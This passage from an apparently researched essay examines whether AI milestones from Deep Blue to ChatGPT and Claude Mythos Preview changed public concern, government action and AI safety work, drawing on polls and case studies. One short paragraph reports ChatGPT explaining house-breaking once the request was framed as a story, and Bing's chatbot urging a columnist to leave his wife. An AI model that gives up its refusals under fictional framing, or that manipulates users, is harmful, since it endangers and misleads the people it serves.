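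Events in 2023 supported Grace's view of the social side. The heads of the companies building the most advanced systems signed the extinction statement, so someone who voiced the same fear at work that summer was agreeing with respected people. Yudkowsky's literal claim held up better. The pause letter did not bring a pause, and experts still disagreed about how close AGI was. ChatGPT nearly met the condition about intelligent conversation, and a later commenter under Yudkowsky's essay asked whether it already had, but no agreement followed.

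The Mathematical Olympiad result is a cleaner test because people had already discussed it as a possible alarm. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the debate, uses an Olympiad gold medal as its example, but only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. They had never agreed on that or any other threshold. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and no government response like that of 2023 followed.

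### How attention fades

Even a milestone that gets everyone's attention will not hold it for long. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), the standard account, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. For some time, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from the current arrangement. They become discouraged or bored, or feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and a newer issue replaces it. For a long time afterward, interest in the problem returns only occasionally and briefly.

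The early stages of the cycle describe AI risk well. MIRI and FHI were the alarmed experts, the public became alarmed in 2023, and the Bletchley summit reflected some of the confidence that the problem could be solved. The veto of California's AI safety bill in 2024 looks like the stage at which people notice the sacrifices a solution would require. According to Downs, issues tend to go through the cycle when most people don't suffer from the problem, when its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when it isn't exciting or has stopped being so. No AI catastrophe has hurt anyone so far, and the risk comes from products that many people like and large companies sell. It is less clear that the subject will become dull, because new versions of AI come out every few months.

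The most important part of the theory for safety work is its claim that the offices and programmes governments set up during a period of alarm usually outlive the interest that created them. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Activity then declined, but not to its old level. In areas where the data cover both sides of the peak, such as defence, welfare and transport, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before.

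That average covers decades, and it counts reorganisations, which may change very little. Still, the pattern fits the new AI offices, which kept hiring after political interest fell. Peters and Hogwood also found that after a peak, governments tend to replace organisations more often than they abolish them. Britain, for example, turned its taskforce into an institute. A short burst of attention can therefore have a lasting effect if someone founds an organisation before it ends.

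### How many people noticed

The evidence of attention differs so much from one milestone to the next that a ranking would be misleading.

| Milestone | Signs of public attention | What most of the coverage was about |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Record internet audience; over 300 accredited press | Human against machine; Kasparov's defeat |
| Watson | *Jeopardy!* ratings 30% above the previous February | Entertainment; IBM's plans for the technology |
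| AlphaGo | Over 200 million viewers, by DeepMind's figure | The match itself; the speed of AI progress; some discussion of control |
| GPT-3 | Text samples that spread online; scattered press articles | How human the writing seemed |
| AlphaFold 2 | News reports, with no event to watch | Biology and new medicines |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Over a million users in a week; months of continuous news | Schools, jobs and cheating, then also catastrophic risk |
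| DeepSeek R1 | Top of Apple's American chart of free apps | Share prices; competition between China and the United States |

AlphaGo has the largest audience figure, 200 million. It comes from *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), an anniversary article by the head of the company that built the program. The article does not explain who counts as having watched, so the figure may include people who saw a few minutes of one game. Google earlier reported tens of millions of live viewers in China, which is compatible with the 200 million but suggests a much smaller core audience.

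Location also matters, because Go is a major game in China, Japan and South Korea but a minority hobby in Britain and the United States, where most of the known AI safety organisations were. When YouGov (2016) asked British adults about the AlphaGo match, it explained in the question that Go was an ancient Chinese board game. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, cites news reports that many South Koreans had become more afraid of AI. If the match moved people, most of them probably lived in places with few AI safety organisations to join.

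Audience figures favour contests, which are broadcast at a set time. GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had no broadcast, so they have no audience figures. News stories could be counted for every milestone, but the press of 1997 and the online media of 2025 are too different for the totals to be comparable. A count would also give a story about Nvidia's share price the same weight as one about human extinction. Myers wrote in *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*, for the World Economic Forum, that interest in AI had "spiked" after AlphaGo's win, but gave no number.

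Search data have other limits as a measure of public attention. Google Trends begins in 2004, seven years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. It shows relative popularity, not the number of searches, and it misses most of the Chinese audience for AlphaGo and DeepSeek R1 because few people in China use Google. Many people also search for "ChatGPT" to reach the website, so a rise in those searches may reflect use of the product more than interest in AI as a public issue.

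### Opinion before and after

Opinion polls show more directly whether a milestone worried people, but only if pollsters asked the same question before and after it. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys cover only one point in time.

The best-known poll from the time of AlphaGo cannot show any effect of the match. The British Science Association published the survey, in which 36% of the public saw AI as a threat to humanity, during the week of the match, and Conn presented it together with news of the match. AlphaGo won the match with its third victory on 12 March 2016. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) had already reported the survey on 11 March, and put the number of responses at more than 2,000. YouGov had finished collecting them by then, very likely before the first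 game on 9 March.

The wording also became stronger as others repeated the result. Conn wrote that 36% "fear AI will destroy humanity", but Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) uses the weaker wording that AI "poses a threat to the long term survival of humanity", which someone could believe while thinking disaster unlikely.

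The 36% figure was not unusually high. Rugg's *Survey Says* reported months before the match that almost half of Britons in a 2015 Sky News survey feared robots could wipe out humanity. In a later poll for Sky, covered in City AM's *Paranoid about androids*, 41% believed that robots would destroy humanity as we know it. The three surveys asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend, but they do show that a large minority of British people gave alarming answers about AI well before AlphaGo. YouGov's own poll about the match, taken three days after the last game, asked 5,018 adults whether they were more excited or afraid about AI's future. The answers split almost evenly three ways, with no option above 37%. Without an earlier poll for comparison, this result can't show whether the match changed people's opinions.

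ChatGPT's effect on public attention is easier to assess. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned.

| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Milestones since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | Minerva; ChatGPT's first two weeks |
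| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | ChatGPT's spread; GPT-4 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | None of the thirteen |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | DeepSeek R1 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Olympiad gold; Claude Mythos Preview; the first of the 2026 proofs |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, but not in the first two weeks after ChatGPT's release. At the end of those two weeks, when ChatGPT was already famous, concern stood at 38%, practically the same as a year earlier. (The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, but not differently enough to hide a jump of that size.) The rise came sometime in the next seven and a half months, during which millions of people tried the system, OpenAI released GPT-4, and well-known scientists and executives signed warnings. Comparing 2022 with 2023 by calendar year would miss this timing and suggest that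 the release itself caused the rise.

This fits Grace's view that it takes people, not just a machine, to change what it is acceptable to fear, but does not prove it. Two weeks may have been too short for most Americans to try ChatGPT. Pew did not poll again until after the letter, the statement and the spread of the product, so these data cannot separate their effects.

British polls show a similar jump on a question closer to AI safety. YouGov has asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and the share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in early 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause rose between the last two polls. YouGov ran the middle poll on 21–23 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, so it serves as a baseline (YouGov, 2022). AI still came far behind nuclear war at 55% and climate change at 38%, and people thought extinction in their own lifetimes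 no more likely than they had a year earlier.

In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% in 2022 and 27% in 2016. Nearly half of the increase since 2016 came before ChatGPT was released. AlphaGo could have contributed to that earlier rise, but so could six years of stories about automation and killer robots.

*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed more than 4,000 British adults in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so the survey is not evidence about the public's reaction to ChatGPT, even though it was published in the middle of the 2023 debate.

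Overall concern about AI in the United States hardly changed after August 2023. Pew polls taken before and after the release of DeepSeek R1 differ by one point. YouGov (2025) asked Americans about advances in AI in early March 2025, about six weeks after R1 became front-page news, and found 54% cautious and 47% concerned. YouGov (2026) repeated the question a year later and got the same two figures.

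The flat average hides rising concern among adults under 30. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that among people over 30, most of the rise in concern came in the first two years. Among adults under 30, the share who are mainly concerned kept rising, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 61% to 73%. Worry about jobs may explain much of this increase in concern, and it need not lead to interest in preventing loss of human control. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 what first came to mind about AI, 52% named everyday effects such as jobs and 17% named its apocalyptic potential.

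Public concern and money for safety work have also moved separately. Concern jumped in 2023 while philanthropic funding was flat, and funding rose sharply in 2025 and 2026 while concern was flat. Government and policy work was the one measure that moved with public opinion, which makes sense because ministers, unlike foundations, have to care what voters think.

### Famous for something else

Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov drew wide public attention but did not lead to AI safety work. *Newsweek* billed the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", and attention afterwards centred on Kasparov, who suggested that a human had secretly helped the machine. The story was about human pride and chess, and it gave worried readers no policy to ask politicians for. There were also hardly any AI safety organisations for them to join at the time.

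Watson's victory drew a similar response, though people joked about it more. Ken Jennings, one of the two beaten champions, wrote beneath a final answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords". IBM used the publicity to promote the technology to hospitals and businesses. The coverage treated the win as entertainment and then as a product launch, although a machine that could handle puns and general knowledge in ordinary English was arguably more unsettling than one that could play chess.

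DeepSeek R1 is a better test, because by January 2025 the field had money, staff and contacts in government. R1 dominated the news for days. On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI systems, lost close to $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Donald Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. Governments reacted to fears about personal data and national security, which the coverage had focused on. Italy's data protection authority moved to block the app, and Australia banned it from official devices. American politicians mainly concluded that the United States had to move faster, which was worse than no attention at all for anyone who wanted AI companies to slow down. So far, no growth in safety work traces back to R1.

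Coverage of AlphaGo did discuss risk. *Rise of the Machines* (Le Roux, 2016), a report for the news agency AFP, opened with experts saying that the result showed the need to keep AI under human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the agency that the world needed "an entirely new discipline of research" for that purpose. Ten weeks later, the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held a hearing on robotics and AI. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint written submission from FHI, the Future of Life Institute and two other groups concerned with existential risk. Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI later that year.

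None of this is growth above the earlier trend, so coverage of AI risk is not enough to set off growth in safety work either. Russell had been warning about advanced AI since at least 2014, and no evidence links the hearing to the match.

In 2023, some of the warnings came from the heads of companies selling AI, whom a minister could dismiss less easily than a worried professor. In 2016, Le Roux could contrast Russell's concerns with the view of Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris who saw no reason to speak of fears. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, stressed at the time that the result was not a defeat for humanity. In 2023, Hassabis signed the extinction statement, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

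The breakthroughs also differed in how long they stayed in the news. AlphaGo's match took a week. Before it ended, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at FHI, predicted to AFP that "the dramatic symbol quickly becomes commonplace", as had happened with chess. ChatGPT stayed in the news until GPT-4 arrived three and a half months later. GPT-4's release prompted the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation founded nine years earlier, to publish its letter, which became one of the biggest AI stories of the year. Existing safety work therefore produced some of the attention that led to more safety work in 2023.

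Technical safety research seems to have depended much less on public attention. It grew most sharply after GPT-3, which most of the public had never heard of, and Pew's 2021 and 2022 polls show almost no change in how worried Americans were about AI.

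## Whether people could use the system themselves

People who use an AI system can try it on their own examples instead of relying on a reporter's. ChatGPT is the best case for testing whether this matters, because its release in November 2022 changed public access to OpenAI's technology much more than the technology itself.

### An existing model behind a free chat window

OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to outsiders in June 2020 through a programming interface, which lets a developer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Applicants had to join a waiting list until OpenAI dropped it in November 2021. Almost anyone could then sign up and type requests into a test page on OpenAI's website, paying by the amount of text after a small free allowance. During 2022 OpenAI added models that followed instructions better, and it grouped the newer ones under the name GPT-3.5. One of these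 came out on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT.

ChatGPT belonged to the same class. According to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the week after the launch, OpenAI trained ChatGPT much as it had trained an earlier instruction-following model, but on conversations. People ranked possible answers, and a learning algorithm then rewarded the model for answers like those they had ranked highly.

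OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that they thought of it as a "research preview". Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, described it to Heaven as an early look at a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, and a way to collect feedback on its flaws. The scientist Liam Fedus said they had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. Early tests only hinted at how popular it would be. Fedus recalled that about 10% of a small test group used it every day, and two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. OpenAI did not decide to launch it until two weeks before the end of November, according to The Verge (2024).

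By early February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS thought ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, faster than TikTok or Instagram. *ChatGPT must be regulated and A.I. 'can be used by bad actors'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying the company had felt "some trepidation" about the release and had not expected so much excitement. She also said it was not too early for regulators to get involved.

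This is close to a natural experiment, in which events happen to change one factor and leave the others mostly alone. Models of about the same ability had been on sale for months without alarming any government, and even the end of the waiting list had made little difference to the public. People could already use the technology, and the main change in November 2022 was that it became free and easy to use, and people could readily see what to do with it.

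The experiment has two flaws. First, training for conversation changed what the system could do as well as how easy it was to use, since ChatGPT could follow up on earlier questions and write more skillfully than its predecessors. Second, governments did not act until the spring, when GPT-4 had replaced the older model for paying subscribers, so their response followed a jump in ability as well as the change in access.

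OpenAI launched ChatGPT with almost no publicity. News coverage came after people had started using it, many of whom posted their conversations online. AlphaGo had drawn coverage even though the public couldn't use it. Direct use may therefore have mattered in 2022 mainly because it generated public attention. Direct use also attracted money. Google, under pressure from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, hurried to bring its own tools to consumers, and the open letter of March 2023 cited an "out-of-control race" between AI developers as a reason to pause.

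### LaMDA, Galactica and the first Claude

Other companies had similar systems in 2022 and made different choices about access.

Google announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021 and kept it inside the company. In June 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA was sentient. He had talked to it at length because his job was to check whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. Google rejected the claim, suspended Lemoine and dismissed him in July. The story made international news, but outsiders could judge the claim only from transcripts he had edited. In August, Google began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in narrow demonstrations, including one limited to conversations about dogs.

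LaMDA therefore had worldwide publicity but hardly any public use, and no visible growth in safety work followed. This is some evidence that direct use matters, though the publicity was poorly suited to drawing people into safety work. People argued about machine consciousness and Lemoine's judgement, and anyone who thought his claim absurd had a reason to ignore the subject. The story also broke less than six months before ChatGPT came out, so a slower effect would be impossible to detect.

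Meta took the opposite approach with Galactica, a model for writing about science. It put a free public demonstration online in mid-November 2022 and took it down about three days later, after users had prompted it to write serious-sounding articles about land squid and the health benefits of eating ground glass. ChatGPT also mixed facts with nonsense, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned its answers because moderators could not keep up with the errors. But people who wanted a poem or a joke from ChatGPT could overlook invented facts, while Meta had promoted Galactica as an aid to researchers, who need accurate ones. Galactica shows that opening a system to everyone is not enough to set off growth in safety work, though it was online too briefly to show what longer access would have done.

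The closest technical match was Claude. Anthropic had a working version by the summer of 2022, built by people who had worked on GPT-3, but did not release it then, partly because it did not want to speed up competition between AI companies. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023. The early version had no effect on the public or on governments, but hardly anyone outside the company knew it existed, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of using a system from the effect of knowing about it.

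| System | Who could use it in 2022 | Publicity | Other differences from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models | Almost anyone, for a fee after a free allowance | Little outside the industry | Less suited to conversation |
| LaMDA | Google staff, then small groups in narrow demonstrations | Worldwide, about sentience | Known through one disputed claim |
| Galactica | Anyone, for about three days | Mostly criticism of its errors | Meant for scientific writing |
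| Claude, early version | Anthropic staff and a few testers | Almost none | Few |
| ChatGPT | Almost anyone, free | Followed its first users | |

The pattern is consistent with lasting, free access being important, but also with ChatGPT simply being the first chatbot good enough and general-purpose enough to hold people's interest. If Anthropic had released early Claude in the summer of 2022, what followed could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

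### What use does to people's views

Using a chatbot can make an abstract worry concrete. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* describes how its writer found it much easier, after ChatGPT's release, to think about AI risk in specific terms and to identify the main obstacles. The writer was already worried, so the post isn't evidence that using a chatbot creates concern.

Users could also see that OpenAI did not fully control its product. ChatGPT refused a direct request for advice on breaking into a house, but explained how to do it when the request was part of a story. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. A company would not have shown either conversation in a demonstration. Safety researchers had described for years how developers cannot reliably make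 an AI system do what they intend, and both conversations were small, harmless examples of this problem.

Using a system can just as easily reassure people. Early users watched ChatGPT fail to multiply algebraic expressions and give up on a puzzle about a family of three, and such failures make a system harder to fear. People who rely on a chatbot at work also have a reason to think well of it.

Polls suggest that using ChatGPT was not the main cause of the 14-point rise in American concern about AI between December 2022 and August 2023. In July 2023, Pew found that only 18% of American adults had ever used it. For users alone to account for the rise, nearly four in five of them would have had to become newly concerned, which is implausible for a product that so many people enjoyed. Much of the rise must have come from people who had only heard or read about ChatGPT.

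Later figures are harder to interpret. Concern has kept rising among adults under 30, who are also the most likely to have used ChatGPT (58% had by 2025, compared with 34% of all adults, according to Pew). But worry about jobs could explain the rise just as well. A better test would recruit people who had never used a chatbot, give one to a randomly chosen group of them, and compare that group's views on AI risk with those of the rest. This gets harder to do every year because fewer such people remain.

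Politicians could use AI systems to make a point without being heavy users. In January 2023, Congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, calling on the US House of Representatives to examine AI. In May, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Both were effective ways to show colleagues what the systems could do, and both would have been harder with a model that only its developer could run. Lieu has a degree in computer science, though, so he probably didn't need a chatbot to interest him in AI. President Biden's exposure to AI was more mixed. Bruce Reed, then his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself, learned about voice cloning, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain.

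### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on deep learning, and in 2023 both began to warn publicly that AI might escape human control. No one else who came to share this concern did more to make it respectable among researchers.

First-hand use plays an important part in Hinton's account, but the model he used was not a public product. He told *Wired* in May 2023 that a few months earlier he had made up a joke and asked PaLM, a Google language model, to explain it. For years he had told people that it would be a long time before AI could say why a joke was funny, and he treated this as a litmus test, but PaLM explained the joke clearly. Few people outside Google, where Hinton worked, could have tried the same thing.

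His other reason was theoretical. The largest language models have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet GPT-4 had absorbed much more general knowledge than any one person. Hinton concluded that these systems might have a better way of learning than the brain. Many copies of the same model can also learn different things and share the results at once, which people cannot do. People can follow this argument without using a chatbot. Hinton left Google that month to speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so.

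ChatGPT had a larger influence on Bengio. He had known the arguments about loss of control for years, partly from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, but had not let them change his work. He dates his change of mind to the winter after ChatGPT's release, when he realised that machines had mastered language much sooner than he had expected and began to worry about the world his young grandson would live in. He signed the pause letter that March, led an international scientific report on AI safety commissioned by governments, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI. His is one of the few cases with a clear path from a milestone to a change of mind to a new safety organisation.

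Both men explained themselves after the fact, and a single vivid moment makes a better story than doubts that build slowly. The same experience also didn't affect everyone the same way. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, had every opportunity to use these systems and continued to dismiss the idea that they threatened humanity. He thought language models lacked basic requirements for intelligence, and their fluent answers did not persuade him otherwise. What people conclude from using a chatbot seems to depend a good deal on what they already believe about how intelligence works.

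Hinton's case may also explain why technical safety research grew after GPT-3, even though most people could not use the model. Private access could have affected researchers inside the AI companies, such as the future founders of Anthropic, in the same way that ChatGPT later affected a wider group.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a government response to a system the public could not use came in April 2026. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that Anthropic had found, in its own tests, that Claude Mythos Preview could discover hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort. The company refused to release the model to the public and offered it only to a small group of vetted companies for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing.

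On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of some of America's largest banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar future models and were taking precautions. OODA Loop names the chiefs of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among those present. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend.

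The bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting, so the word "summons" makes the briefing sound a little more dramatic than it was. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, pointed this out when he confirmed the briefing in a television interview. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes the interview. Still, the two most senior economic officials in the United States rarely brief bank chiefs about one company's software.

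Regulators elsewhere acted too:

- **Canada:** in April the federal banking regulator emailed the technology chiefs of banks and named Mythos in its warning. Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, reports that the email became public under access-to-information rules. The regulator's concern, as The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) describes it, was that advanced models could increase attacks and leave banks less time to find and fix weaknesses.
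- **The eurozone:** in May the European Central Bank told banks to repair their systems faster. American regulators had set no formal expectations by then, according to Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. In July the central bank set a deadline of 31 October for closing security gaps related to AI. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, notes that the order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.
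- **The US Congress:** the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that made it harder for them to criticise banks, arguing that these could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* covers the appeal.

The Federal Reserve issued its warning without access to Mythos. It still had no access at least three months later, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), while other institutions had used the time to start patching their systems. Fed officials must therefore have based the warning on other people's accounts of the model, and Anthropic was an obvious source. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the company had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the government before the announcement, and concludes that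 the bank meeting grew out of those talks.

A trusted briefing can therefore replace direct use, at least for officials responsible for a particular risk. But experience with earlier systems may still have mattered. By 2026 people had been familiar with ordinary chatbots for more than three years, so the claim that a new one could break into software did not sound like science fiction. In February 2019, before anyone had that experience, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, no treasury secretary called in the banks, and OpenAI released the full model that November. GPT-2 was far weaker and posed no comparable threat, so familiarity explains only part of the difference between the two reactions.

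The response to Mythos also overlaps only partly with AI safety work. A wave of attacks on banks would be a severe harm from advanced AI, so preparing for one counts as safety work. But the regulators asked banks to fix their software and did not ask AI companies to show that they could control their models, which many of the 2023 signatories had wanted. The officials had heard about one danger from Mythos and responded to it, whereas people who used ChatGPT worried about many different things.

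### Being overtaken at work

People can also encounter AI without choosing to, when it does their job better than they can. Professional game players were among the first this happened to, but Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Garry Kasparov did not go into AI safety. Fan, the European Go champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in a private match in October 2015 and then helped DeepMind test it. Lee retired in 2019, saying AI was an opponent nobody could defeat. Kasparov wrote a mostly optimistic book about working with machines.

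In 2026 some mathematicians also turned to AI safety. When Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal on 23 July, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes him the next day as saying that he would use his new publicity to "direct people into AI safety as much as I can". On 8 September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded and will serve as scientific director. It plans to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for measuring the risks of AI (Hemmadi, 2026). Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* adds that the institute will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, will run seminars and working groups like a university department, and will publish through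 blogs and lecture notes when peer review would be too slow. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027.

In May, an OpenAI model settled a geometry problem that Tsimerman had once tried to solve, and he called the result "a really impressive piece of work". He expects AI to become much better than professional mathematicians at what they currently do, and soon. But his worry about extinction came before the proof. He had watched AI with growing concern for about a decade, and in 2025 he and Andrew Critch, a friend from a mathematics camp who works on AI risk, published a classification of ways AI could kill all or almost all of humanity. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that even before the medal, he had stopped accepting graduate students who were not engaging with AI. The events of 2026 probably had more effect on when he changed careers and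 how large an audience he had than on what he believed.

Efforts to recruit mathematicians also started before the proofs. In October 2024, Lionel Levine of Cornell University gave a talk in Cambridge, *Math for AI Safety*, on what mathematicians could contribute. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* ran for six weeks in late 2025, and its organisers already thought many mathematicians wanted to help. The Fields Institute, Canada's main mathematics institute, has since advertised two-year research posts in the subject on its *Centre for Mathematical AI* page.

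Most mathematicians seem more worried about mathematics than about existential risk from AI. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers between 17 September and 8 October. Nearly 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the last couple of months. The organisers also published about half of the written comments, chosen at random. One respondent wrote that the main career change they were considering was a move into AI safety, if they became worried enough about existential risk and believed they could make a difference. Three others were more worried about human extinction than about any harm to their profession. "I'm more primitively worried whether there will be people to do math," one of them wrote. The full set may contain about twice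 as many comments like these, which would still be a small minority. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through department mailing lists, so the percentages may not represent young mathematicians in general.

Senior mathematicians and their funders have also focused on the profession. In early August a group of them met at OpenAI's offices to discuss what would be left for people to do, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) reports. In October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI, one and a half times the initial grant behind Tsimerman's institute. But Understanding AI's reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in July and found many of them optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal on the same day as Tsimerman, expects AI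 to handle technical details while people come up with new theories.

Some of those who do leave go to companies that build AI. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, feared AI and then joined Axiom Math, which develops proof-checking tools and was last valued at $1.6 billion. Ono told Physics Today that he holds shares in the company. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, written by a mathematician, criticizes leading researchers for moving to OpenAI without having considered existential risk for even five minutes. Computer vision researchers reacted similarly to AlexNet, adopting the technology that had outperformed their own methods.

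The same writer still sees an opportunity. A year earlier, colleagues had responded to talk of extinction with incredulous stares. In 2026 they still stared, but then asked what they should do. In one-on-one conversations, the writer has persuaded about 20 friends, colleagues and students that the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5%, though they may not have changed jobs as a result. The writer thinks these conversations worked because the listeners already trusted the writer. AI's success at mathematics made these listeners willing to listen, but somebody still had to explain why AI might be dangerous and suggest what they could do about it.

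## How general the system appeared

People who see AI do one thing well tend to prepare for AI that does that one thing. The bank regulators who heard about Claude Mythos Preview worried about banking software, and most of the mathematicians who saw AI prove theorems worried about mathematics. A system that seems able to do almost anything could instead give people a reason to think about what later systems will do in other fields.

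"General" can mean three things. A system is general if it can do many tasks. A method is general if engineers can use it to build systems for many tasks, even if each system does only one. And a system can appear general to observers, whether or not it is. Only the appearance can explain how people responded at the time. The best evidence for it is what they wrote then, because anyone looking back after ChatGPT knows which methods succeeded.

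| System | What it could do | Where else the method worked | How most observers took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Play chess | Almost nowhere | A chess machine |
| AlexNet | Label photographs | Nearly everywhere | An advance in computer vision |
| DQN | Play Atari games, with a separately trained network for each | Many kinds of trial-and-error learning | A promising asset for Google |
| AlphaGo | Play Go | Other games, and later some science and mathematics | Disputed |
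| AlphaFold 2 | Predict protein shapes | Mostly other problems in biology | A tool for biologists |
| GPT-3 | Attempt almost any task in writing | Nearly everywhere | A clever mimic, or a step towards general AI |

### AlexNet and the Atari player

AlexNet could only label photographs, but its method, training a large neural network on examples using graphics chips, turned out to work on a wide range of problems. As early as November 2012, the *New York Times* reported that deep learning was producing gains in computer vision, speech recognition and the search for new drugs. But people could see this range only if they knew what the same technique was doing in other laboratories, because AlexNet itself didn't show it.

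Two people who saw early on that results like AlexNet's mattered went on to help found Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei recalls that he had stayed out of AI because it wasn't really working, until he saw AlexNet and similar results around 2012 or 2013. He was finishing a doctorate in neuroscience at the time. Another founder was then a journalist. In Anthropic's *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's founders, he remembers drawing graphs in 2014 of scores on ImageNet, the test that AlexNet had become known for. He tried to get stories about them published, and people thought he was "completely mad".

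Both men were speaking after their bets had succeeded, and people who saw the same graphs and did nothing about AI risk don't get interviewed. But their stories suggest how AlexNet could have contributed to safety work without any visible growth by 2014. It drew a few people into AI who turned to safety years later.

DQN made it easier to see that its method was general, because the same design learned multiple Atari games. DeepMind encouraged this view. When Google bought the company in January 2014, weeks after the Atari paper came out, DeepMind's website advertised "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014).

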